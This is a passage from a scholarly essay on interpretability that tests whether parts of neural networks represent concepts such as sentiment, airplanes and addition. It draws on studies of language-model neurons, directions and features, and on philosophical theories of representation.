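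Another experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest raises a doubt about coactivation. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford collection, the accuracy of the classifier that used all neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.16%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole sentence stayed at about 89% in both cases. The final state thus follows the last word more than the sentence as a whole. Donnelly and Roegiest did not report this test for the sentiment neuron alone, but a test of whether that neuron represents the sentiment of a review should include reviews that end on a word of the opposite tone.

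### Removing sentiment from a running model

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, removed sentiment from running language models by removing a direction in their activations, without retraining them afterwards. They looked for this direction using simple made-up film reviews from one template, in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. Several methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), gave similar directions.

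To test coactivation, the researchers used ordinary web text and GPT-2, a small language model. They took the words with the highest and lowest 0.1% of activations along the direction and asked GPT-4, a much larger model, to label them in context. GPT-4's labels matched the direction in over 90% of cases. This is evidence of precision only, because it leaves out everything between the extremes. The direction's response to negation is better evidence that it tracks sentiment and not just a list of pleasant words. In "You never fail", the activation at "fail" is negative in the first layers and becomes positive later. The activation along the DAS direction changed sign in 96% of 27 such examples.

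To test functional role, Tigges and colleagues had a model with 2.8 billion parameters label sentences from the Stanford collection. They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they fixed the activation along the sentiment direction at its average, for every word and in every layer, accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The model had lost 38 of the 50 percentage points that separated it from chance. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports this as a 76% loss. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On full-length IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

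They also swapped the direction's value between positive and negative texts in one layer of a smaller model. Swapping the DAS direction's value reversed the model's answer for all of the made-up reviews but only 53.5% of the Stanford phrases. The Stanford result is more informative because DAS had optimized the direction for its effect on made-up reviews. A direction found by sorting activations into two clusters, without using the model's output, reversed the answer for 14.8% of the Stanford phrases, and a random direction did so for 0.6%.

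The experiments also show that the result of a coactivation test depends on what counts as an instance. The direction was active at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction at the commas alone, accuracy fell from 100% to 82%. Replacing the entire activations at the commas with their average lowered accuracy by 19 points, about the same as the 18 points lost by removing the direction, so sentiment was nearly all that mattered for this task at those positions. The model apparently uses a comma to store a summary of the clause before it. The instances therefore include positive and negative clauses as well as words. A researcher who counted only emotional words would record the activations at commas as false positives.

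The sentiment direction passes both tests to a considerable degree. This doesn't contradict the results for the sentiment neuron, which come from a different kind of model and from classifiers retrained after each removal. A new classifier trained on the activations left after removing the direction might recover much of the sentiment. The model itself still scored 12 points above chance after the removal, so some information about sentiment must have remained.

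### What would count as a part for addition

Freiesleben illustrates his definition with a network that has a part for addition. The part is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network can no longer solve common addition problems.

Taken literally, the example sets a test that is too easy to pass. The whole first layer of a language model is active in every addition, and the model could not add without it, but the model also needs that layer for everything else it does. A part that represents addition should also be less active when the model is not adding, and removing it should leave other abilities largely intact.

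Addition also differs from airplanes and sentiment, which are in the input, because it is an operation the network performs. When a model completes "36 + 59 =", some parts may covary with 36 or 59, others with 95, and others may compute 95 from 36 and 59. Parts that covary with a number represent that number and may be just as active when the model subtracts. Studies of arithmetic have found candidates of each kind.

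### Many neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem and measured how much this changed the probabilities of both problems' answers. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly normal performance on each operation.

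Many of these neurons follow simple rules. In 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another might be active because the first number is even. Many of these neurons raise the scores of answers that fit their rule, and the right answer gets the highest score because it fits more of the active rules than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

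They tested coactivation by comparing the problems that most activated a neuron with the problems a rule applies to. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they counted the neuron as following the rule. By this fairly lenient standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

They then set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Average accuracy on problems to which the rule applies fell by 29 points from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. They say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons miss cases that their rule covers and because other rules still support the right answer. In a second experiment, they removed neurons whose rules applied to each problem. In the model Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

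No single neuron here fits Freiesleben's example, because each is active for only some additions. The neurons for addition could fit it as a group, but only about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model also relies on such a group when the same problem is written differently. They wrote the same calculations as formulas, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons in the later layers of three Llama models separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Fixing more of the shared neurons at their average activations quickly ruined performance, whereas fixing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

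Next, Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations of the same neurons, not from separate mechanisms.

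These neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run also copies over the right answer, which makes the high success rate less surprising. The experiment shows that the rest of the network uses these neurons' activations in much the same way in every format. It does not show why the neurons had the wrong activations in the failed run. Earlier layers may not have passed on the right numbers.

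The shared neurons' rules were also partly the same across formats. For addition, 53.9% of these neurons had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. For subtraction, only 23.5% did, although the sets of rules still overlapped far more than expected by chance.

### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied directions instead of neurons. They found that three language models represent a number *a* approximately as a combination of nine quantities:

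a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine works like a dial that completes a turn every T numbers. Together with the first quantity, which simply grows with *a*, the dials form a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model can turn each dial by the second number:

| Dial | 36 | 59 | Position after adding |
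|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T = 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| T = 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The dial for 100 points to 95 on its own, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial for 10, so that dial can determine the last digit even if the dial for 100 is slightly off.

To test whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix's values for *a*. This raised the score of the answer to *a* + *b* by 7.21 in the best layer. Copying the complete activations for *a* raised it by 8.34, so the helix accounts for about 86% of the effect with only nine quantities. A standard summary of the activations, also using nine quantities, raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial in *a* raised it by 3.09. Removing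 the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing all the activations.

The helix therefore passes both tests for the value of a number, but not for addition. When the same experiment was run with subtracting 23, the helix achieved 7.05 out of 7.45. It did less well on multiplying by 1.5, achieving 5.16 out of 7.86 compared with 6.65 for the standard summary. The model may use additional structure for that task.

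The parts of the model that combine the helices for two numbers would be better candidates for representing addition. In GPT-J, blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. With all but about 1% of its neurons fixed at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices into one.

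The dials and the rules of thumb are partly two descriptions of the same thing. For example, a neuron that is active when the answer is even follows a rule of thumb, and its activity also repeats with a period of 2. The two studies differ mainly on whether the neurons together carry out an orderly procedure.

### The same sum for numbers and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to finding one part of a model that does all addition. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February, although it could in principle move around a circle of twelve months instead.

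Using DAS, the researchers found small sets of directions that carry the inputs and the result at the last word of the question. By editing these directions just before the block of neurons in layer 18, they could change which month the model used from the question with nearly 100% success. Immediately after the block, that success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now reliably change the result. The same shift happened at layer 18 in all the tasks, including ordinary sums.

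They then copied the result between tasks. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce "February", and it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of question. In the other direction, copying the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should produce 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

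The second experiment also helps show that the directions represent the sum rather than the month. Nine months and twenty-one months both lead to September, but the copied results produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other. The effect was also specific, since none of the copied results made the model answer a sum with the name of a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Groups of these neurons each compute the sum on a dial with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. Directions fitted only to ordinary sums could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to make the dials ten times larger than normal. They suggest that these directions alone may not fully override the later layers.

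### Two paths in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used different parts again. They trained a replacement for the blocks of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, made up of 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so they could not have used its explanation to choose which parts to test.

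The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. It was also active in citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which the model can work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

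This precise prediction, in a setting far from ordinary sums, is strong evidence for this one case. It doesn't show how often the method works, and Lindsey and colleagues report that it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The feature represents one entry in the addition table, 6 + 9. If both last digits are random, only one sum in fifty pairs a 6 with a 9, so the feature is inactive in almost every addition.

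### The right digit behind a wrong answer

A model can also contain the right result and still give a wrong answer. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Small probes on the last layer's activations could read both the correct digit and the wrong digit that the model was about to write.

They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, this quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the true value were 0.98 and the model's estimate were 1.01, the model would carry 1 instead of 0, and the digit would be one too high. This fits the errors they observed, which were mostly off by one and occurred when the quantity was close to a whole number.

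For these wrong answers, the correct digit passes a coactivation test but does not determine the output. The model may never have worked out the right digit, because a probe trained on correct answers may separate 0.98 from 1.01 more accurately than the model's own last step does. In that case the activations contain the information needed to find the right digit, and the probe does the final rounding. Feucht and colleagues found a clearer case in questions about months that the model had answered wrongly. When they copied the result into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model could therefore use the information, but it failed to convert the sum into a month.

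### Does any part represent addition?

Measured against Freiesleben's example, the candidates compare as follows:

| Part | Active in every addition? | What it represents, on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron in Nikankin and colleagues | No, only where its rule applies | A property of the numbers or the answer |
| All the important neurons for addition | Yes, as a group | Addition, though many also serve other operations |
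| The helix in Kantamneni and Tegmark | Yes, but also in other calculations | The value of a number |
| One feature in Lindsey and colleagues | No, in about one sum in fifty | One entry in the addition table |
| The shared directions in Feucht and colleagues | Yes, in all four tasks | The sum |

No single neuron or feature in these studies meets the definition for addition, which agrees with Freiesleben's doubts about single units. The 28 neurons in layer 18 have to work as a group because each contributes to only one of the dials.

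The evidence that a group of parts represents addition is good, but some of it follows from how the parts were chosen. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues chose their neurons for their effect on arithmetic, so we should expect removing them to damage arithmetic. Results are more informative when nobody selected the parts to produce them. For example, directions fitted to ordinary sums also steer answers about weekdays, and a feature found in the sum 36 + 59 also helps to date a journal.

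It is also uncertain whether the group represents addition specifically. Naganna and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected, so the group, unlike the first layer, is not needed for everything the model does. But more than half of the neurons important for addition also matter for another operation, so "arithmetic" is the safer label. To defend the narrower claim, a researcher could remove only the 45% that are unique to addition and check whether the model can still subtract.

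## Whether the two tests are enough

The shared directions in Llama 3.1 8B track a sum, and changing them changes the answer as a different sum would. But even when a part meets both conditions, it can still be unclear what the part represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from neuroscience. The optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and has a causal role in catching prey. Researchers have known this for decades, but they still debate whether the region represents flies, food, or any small dark thing that moves.

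### Mistakes and broader concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog. Suppose a horse in poor light causes the same state. We could say that the state represents dogs and was mistaken, or that it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and was right. Correlations don't rule out the second description, and it fits them better than the first.

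Unit 150 raises the same problem if it is active for airplanes and also for a gull over a beach. The unit could also be polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use this term only if interventions on a neuron influence the behaviour associated with each of its concepts, so such a neuron passes both tests for each. To find out which description fits, a researcher could lower the unit's activation on the photograph of the beach:

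| What the unit represents | Expected effect on the beach photograph |
|---|---|
| Airplanes, and it is wrong about the gull | "Beach" becomes more likely and "airfield" less likely |
| Airplanes and, separately, gulls | "Beach" becomes less likely |
| Anything that flies | All scenes with open sky become less likely, including beaches and airfields |

Besides the criteria for information and use, Harding adds one for errors, which requires that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. The motive is practical, because people often study a model to explain and repair its failures, and "the model took this for something else" is a common explanation.

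In Harding's example, engineers have trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suspects that BERT took the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a noun, while leaving other information alone. Harding calls any such change a modify intervention. If q is the answer that the activations should indicate, the intervention a has to satisfy:

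D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

As in the conditions for removal, g_Z is a probe, h(s) stands for the activations and D_KL is the divergence between two distributions. The condition must again hold for all plausible probes, and information about other properties should stay nearly unchanged. If q is the true answer, as it is here, the change is a correct intervention. For example, if the true answer is "noun" and the change raised the probability a probe gave it from 20% to 90%, the divergence from the truth would drop from 2.32 bits to 0.15.

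If BERT rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical after the correction, the original activations misrepresented "waltzes". Harding requires both this improvement and the loss of performance after a removal to come about in an expected way. One could check this by making the same correction in "John danced waltzes across room the", which BERT should still classify as ungrammatical. If BERT classifies this sentence as grammatical too, the intervention probably just pushed the model towards the output "grammatical".

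The experiment can also show that the mistake lies elsewhere. Suppose the probes already indicate a noun, but BERT still rejects the sentence. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, meaning that the information is represented correctly but the rest of the system uses it wrongly. Something like this happened when Llama computed the right sum for a question about months but named the wrong month.

How much the third criterion adds to the two tests depends on how one reads it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes it to mean, intuitively, that one can causally intervene on a representation. On this reading, any part of a model that passes a precise test of functional role can misrepresent. For example, editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board made its activations indicate a disc that was not there.

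Neither of Freiesleben's conditions requires that some of the model's own mistakes come from wrong values in the part, or that correcting these values repairs the mistakes. A stricter reading would require both. But it would be odd to deny that a part represents airplanes just because it has never been wrong about one. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the possibility of error is more a condition on a good theory of content than a way to work out what a particular state represents. On this view, a researcher need not find an error in every part. Where errors do occur, correcting them is one of the best ways to tell whether a part represents "airplane" or "airplane or gull".

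### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Harding relates the third criterion to varitel semantics, a theory of representation that the philosopher Nicholas Shea published in 2018. According to the theory, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property, and this information helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. A representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. Such errors usually make the system perform worse, so whether its representations are correct helps explain whether the system succeeds or fails.

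One can object that a network is never wrong by its own standard. Suppose a language model continues a post from a conspiracy forum with the claim that the earth is flat. Training rewarded the model for predicting text, and such posts do make this claim, so the model has predicted well. The output is an error only by the standard of a reader who cares about the shape of the earth.

For many properties, training supplies the missing standard. Whenever the scene network classified a beach as an airfield, the training procedure counted an error and adjusted the weights. If a unit's response to gulls causes this mistake, the unit is wrong by the standard used to train it. Likewise, a language model that gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" will usually have a higher loss than one that favors "are".

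This answer makes representation depend on a system's history, which raises a puzzle about systems that have none. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person, known as "Swampman". Nothing in Swampman's past shaped its brain for any purpose, so it is unclear whether it has thoughts about anything. Landau and Keren report Shea's answer that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it once Swampman begins to learn from its successes and failures. The functions that matter can therefore come from learning or design as well as from evolution. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of the scene network, unit 150 would pass both tests there too. Freiesleben's definition excludes this case only because it is about learned concepts.

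The appeal to training doesn't help in the flat earth case, because the standard there is about what people write. Engineers usually train language models further with different objectives, which Harding notes makes it harder to say which task the model's states serve. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as a process that stabilises behaviour. Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task. If the task is judging grammar, BERT is wrong about "waltzes", whatever its activations mean independently of human interpretation. Freiesleben can do the same, because he is concerned with the kind of representation found in scientific models, not mental content.

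The standard also affects which inputs to use for the coactivation test. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes theories based on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned from theories based on its present environment. Suppose a unit correlates with airplanes in the training photographs but responds mostly to wind turbines in the photographs users now supply. On the first kind of theory, it misrepresents turbines as airplanes, while on the second it may represent turbines. Researchers who make a claim about a deployed network should state which set of inputs they mean.

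Geiger and colleagues raise a difficulty that remains even when the task is fixed. Suppose a simple causal model, with a variable for whether two objects are the same, predicts a network's behaviour except on one pair of objects. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair. But a more complicated causal model could include the exception and fit the network perfectly, leaving no error to explain. We can therefore speak of misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler, less accurate model. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler models may generally predict new behaviour better. The second reason is easy to check for unit 150 with new photographs. A long list of exceptions adds nothing if "airplane" predicts the unit's effects on those photographs about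 as well.

### The role that the second test presupposes

Freiesleben's second condition refers to "the functional role of the concept C in the prediction", so it seems to assume that the concept already has a role there. If the only evidence for this role is that removing unit 150 makes airfields harder to recognise, the argument is circular. The researcher calls the loss "the role of airplanes" by assuming that the unit represents airplanes, which is what the loss was supposed to show.

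Researchers can escape the circle by measuring the role before they choose a part. They could paint the airplanes out of photographs of airfields, see how many airfields the network still recognises, and then repeat the comparison without the unit. The results might look like this:

| Airfields recognised | With airplanes | Airplanes painted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
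| Unit removed | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

The first row shows that airplanes in the picture affect the prediction, and this result requires no assumptions about the inside of the network. The second row shows that most of their effect depends on the unit. Painting over an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture would show how much the editing itself harms the prediction.

Biologists reason similarly about the frog. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs apparently hunted cardboard cutouts as they hunted worms, although the cutouts shared only the worms' general shape and movement. This suggests that the frogs detect prey by those features. Baker and colleagues add that such inferences fail if the animal relies on a different mechanism in unnatural conditions. The same could be true of a network shown retouched photographs.

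Fixing the role in advance leaves some problems unsolved. Painting out an airplane also removes a shiny tube with horizontal bars, so the 25 points measure the role of whatever disappeared from the picture. Only contrasting instances can separate the role of the airplane from the role of these visual features. If the difference in the first row were zero, airplanes would have no role in this prediction, and an intervention would have nothing to remove. Reporting this as a failed test would be misleading, because the unit might still represent airplanes for another task. A person's list of expected effects may also leave out uses that no person would think of, so a network could fail the test because it uses the concept in an unfamiliar way.

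Requiring outputs to change in an expected way could also let researchers keep a claim whatever the result. If removing a part has an unexpected effect, Harding suggests taking this as evidence that the intervention disturbed some other property. That may well be true, but researchers could give the same explanation for any unexpected effect. They should therefore use probes to check for side effects before looking at the output. If they find none and the effect is still unexpected, the result counts against the claim.

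### Concepts and their proxies

People can do much more with the concept "airplane" than recognise airfields. They know that airplanes have wings and carry passengers, and they can use the concept to understand a story about a delayed flight. Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks have proxies for concepts instead of the concepts themselves. A proxy stands in for a concept only in certain contexts, just as a person who votes for an absent colleague does not take over the colleague's other duties.

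Boge defines a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks, as something in a network that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in the set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it. The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge thinks that a regression model with a term for socio-economic status presumably has a proxy for it, and an automatic door one for "person", though in both cases people put the proxy there. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies themselves, sometimes for features that no person has a concept of.

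A proxy lacks connections to other concepts. Boge adopts a modest account of concepts, in which they are fairly stable, open to revision, and combinable with other concepts. One of his examples is Alex, a parrot that could tell whether objects had the same colour or the same shape, even when the colours were new to the test. He cites a proposal that an animal has the concept of a colour only if it also has concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. A network might label dogs correctly without connecting "dog" with legs, fur and ears. A slight change to the task can then reveal the missing connection by leading the network to make a mistake that nobody with the concept would make.

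The two tests cannot distinguish a concept from a proxy that does everything the concept does on the tasks tested. Testing on more tasks helps. For example, directions fitted to ordinary sums also steered answers about months and weekdays, which is evidence of the kind of connection Boge has in mind. Revision is harder to test, because both of Freiesleben's conditions apply to a finished network, while Boge wants to know whether a concept can acquire new connections as learning continues. Testing that would require training the network further and checking whether the same part takes on a new role without losing the old one.

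Freiesleben can accept much of this, because he thinks learning a concept is a matter of degree. Unit 150 can represent airplanes in his sense even if the network has only a proxy for airplanes in Boge's. The disagreement matters when someone infers that, because the unit represents airplanes, the network will handle them sensibly in a new situation.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tried a more demanding specification, which they based on Fodor's theory of concepts. They made 18 classes of simple drawings with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline, so a "dax" consisted of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal arrangement. They ran the drawings through five image networks, three of them pretrained on other images, and trained a linear classifier on each network's output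 to predict the names. Then they applied four tests:

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The predicted name depends on the features that define the class | About 98% correct, but less if colours in the training data were misleading |
| Type | A probe for "oval" also works in combinations it has not seen | Passed, with about 75% accuracy in the hardest condition |
| Modularity | After the removal of layout, probes can still read shape and outline | Largely passed |
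| Causality | After the removal of layout, the classifier can only guess the layout but still gets the rest right | All five networks failed |

After the removal, probes could barely detect the layout, but the classifier still distinguished horizontal from vertical classes far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may also encode "dax" as a whole, and that the classifier relies on this. They acknowledge that the removal method may also explain the result. It removed only the most salient direction for the concept, and removing more directions also worsened performance on all the other concepts. The causal test is also limited because it examined a classifier they had added, which may not use the activations as the network's own later layers would.

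The causality test is closest to Freiesleben's functional role condition. The networks mostly met the requirements that go beyond his definition but failed the causality test, which his definition already covers. The study therefore gives no reason to think that his tests are too easy, but it shows how to test whether a concept keeps its identity in new combinations, which he does not require.

### Lists from neuroscience and philosophy

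Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains, and have developed their own criteria. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence they use into four kinds. Let s be the feature of interest, such as the ripeness of an apple, r the neural response, and n any other feature, such as the apple's colour. Three of the four dimensions are:

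sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

I is mutual information and H is entropy, as in the discussion of probes. Sensitivity is high if one can infer the ripeness from the response, and specificity is high if one can infer the response from the ripeness. Invariance is high if, among equally ripe apples, the colour makes no difference to the response. The fourth dimension, functionality, is causal and requires that later processes use the information, for example in deciding whether to eat the apple.

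A unit can pass the coactivation test even if its activation also depends on something other than the concept, and the formulas measure this. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 for dark photographs without an airplane, 1 for bright ones without an airplane, 2 for dark ones with an airplane and 3 for bright ones with an airplane, and all four kinds are equally common. The unit is always more active when there is an airplane, so it passes the coactivation test, and its sensitivity is 1. But only one of the two bits of information in its activation is about airplanes, so its specificity is 0.5. Its invariance to brightness is 0, because brightness accounts for all the remaining variation. Pohl and colleagues don't treat such scores as disqualifying, and they don't expect any real neuron to have perfect specificity.

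Their evidence for functionality is much like Freiesleben's. Some neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion. When researchers electrically stimulated these neurons, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Damage to the same area impaired the perception of motion.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, but doesn't claim that all are necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about a feature, the system can use this information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto illustrates the last condition. It carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but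 people use only the information about the streets to find their way.

Yetman deliberately requires robust behaviour rather than success. Someone who always aligns a map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using the map. Yetman therefore disagrees with Shea, whose theory ties correct representation to success.

Robustness matters because, in Yetman's view, the main alternative to representation is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. As evidence that language models do more than look up stored answers, Yetman cites a study in which a model was given 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and then asked to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers systematically rotated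 the pairing of codes and names, which preserved the relations between colours but made memorised pairs useless, the figure was 36%. With randomly shuffled pairs, it was 13%.

A memorised list could pass both of Freiesleben's tests if a researcher used only training photographs. The unit would be active for the airplanes on the list, and removing it would make those photographs harder to classify. Testing on new inputs closes this gap, and most of the better studies do so, but the definition doesn't mention it. Set side by side, the lists compare as follows:

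| Requirement | Freiesleben | Harding | Pohl and colleagues | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part carries information about the property | Coactivation | Information | Sensitivity | Information |
| Little else affects the part | – | – | Specificity, invariance | – |
| The system can exploit the information | – | Restrictions on probes | – | Exploitability |
| The part has a causal role | Functional role | Use | Functionality | Role |
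| The behaviour holds up in new conditions | – | – | – | Behaviour |
| The part can be wrong | – | Misrepresentation | – | – |

All four lists contain a version of both tests. The other rows are mostly about how to carry out the tests well. Specificity and invariance require testing with contrasting instances, and robustness requires new ones. Only the last row adds a different kind of requirement.

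### Information that the network does not use

Other researchers would say the two tests are too strict. The energy direction in the pendulum network, for example, was easy to read but had no detectable role in predicting the next state. By Freiesleben's definition, the direction doesn't represent energy in this prediction, but many engineers and neuroscientists would say it does.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which the word "represent" is used. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be in a format that the system could use, which researchers often test with a linear probe. At the third, the system must actually use the information. They do not rank the levels, because each serves different research. For example, an engineer who wants to adapt a network to a new task needs information in a usable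 format, even if the original network ignored it.

What is useful also changes with the task. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls is normally irrelevant, but it becomes important if the rat wants to climb out. Neurons involved in short-term memory may hold information that never affects an animal's behavior because it turns out not to matter. Pohl and colleagues similarly argue that a brain may represent a feature only when a task requires it, so the absence of a response during other tasks is not strong evidence against representation.

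Freiesleben's definition can cover these cases if the claim specifies which prediction it is about. For example, the energy direction did have a role in predicting the pendulum's turning point. For short-term memory, one can measure the effect on later parts of the system instead of on behaviour.

Dropping the second test altogether would be risky in large networks. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and co-authors, who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a property grows with the size of a model. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models' representations disappeared. So the more parts of a model a researcher has searched, the weaker the evidence from coactivation alone.

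### Doing without representation

Some would drop the word "represents" entirely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that explaining a network by its features already means explaining it by its representations. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) observes that much research with probes and edits assumes this approach is appropriate, often without drawing on the philosophical literature. Freiesleben co-wrote an earlier paper arguing that networks represent only conditional probabilities, and he mentions that Kieval argues against representational approaches to networks in general.

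Harding says that, on such a view, it would be misleading to describe a network as representing nouns or airplanes. Correct explanations would describe either how the network transforms lists of numbers or which outputs it gives for which inputs, but not intermediate steps that operate on properties such as "noun". Harding finds it compelling that current models do represent linguistic properties, but the proposed definition doesn't depend on this.

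Sceptics have a reasonable case against the word "represents". Every result in the earlier sections can be stated without it, in sentences such as "the activation is higher for these photographs" and "removing the unit lowers accuracy on those", which claim no more than the experiment measured. The word also means little in much of machine learning, where, as Yetman complains, it can refer to almost any state between input and output. And good performance does not require an internal map. Yetman imagines a driver who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. She could consult a map, try every road, or follow a rule such as "take every second right turn", and anyone who knew only that she had arrived could not tell which method she had used.

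A representational claim can cover many situations with one explanation. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. If we suppose that the squirrel represents the feeder and its surroundings, we can explain all its routes in the same way, whereas a description of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route. Likewise, someone who had recorded only how a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku affected the model's answer to 36 + 59 would have had no reason to expect the feature to help work out a journal's date.
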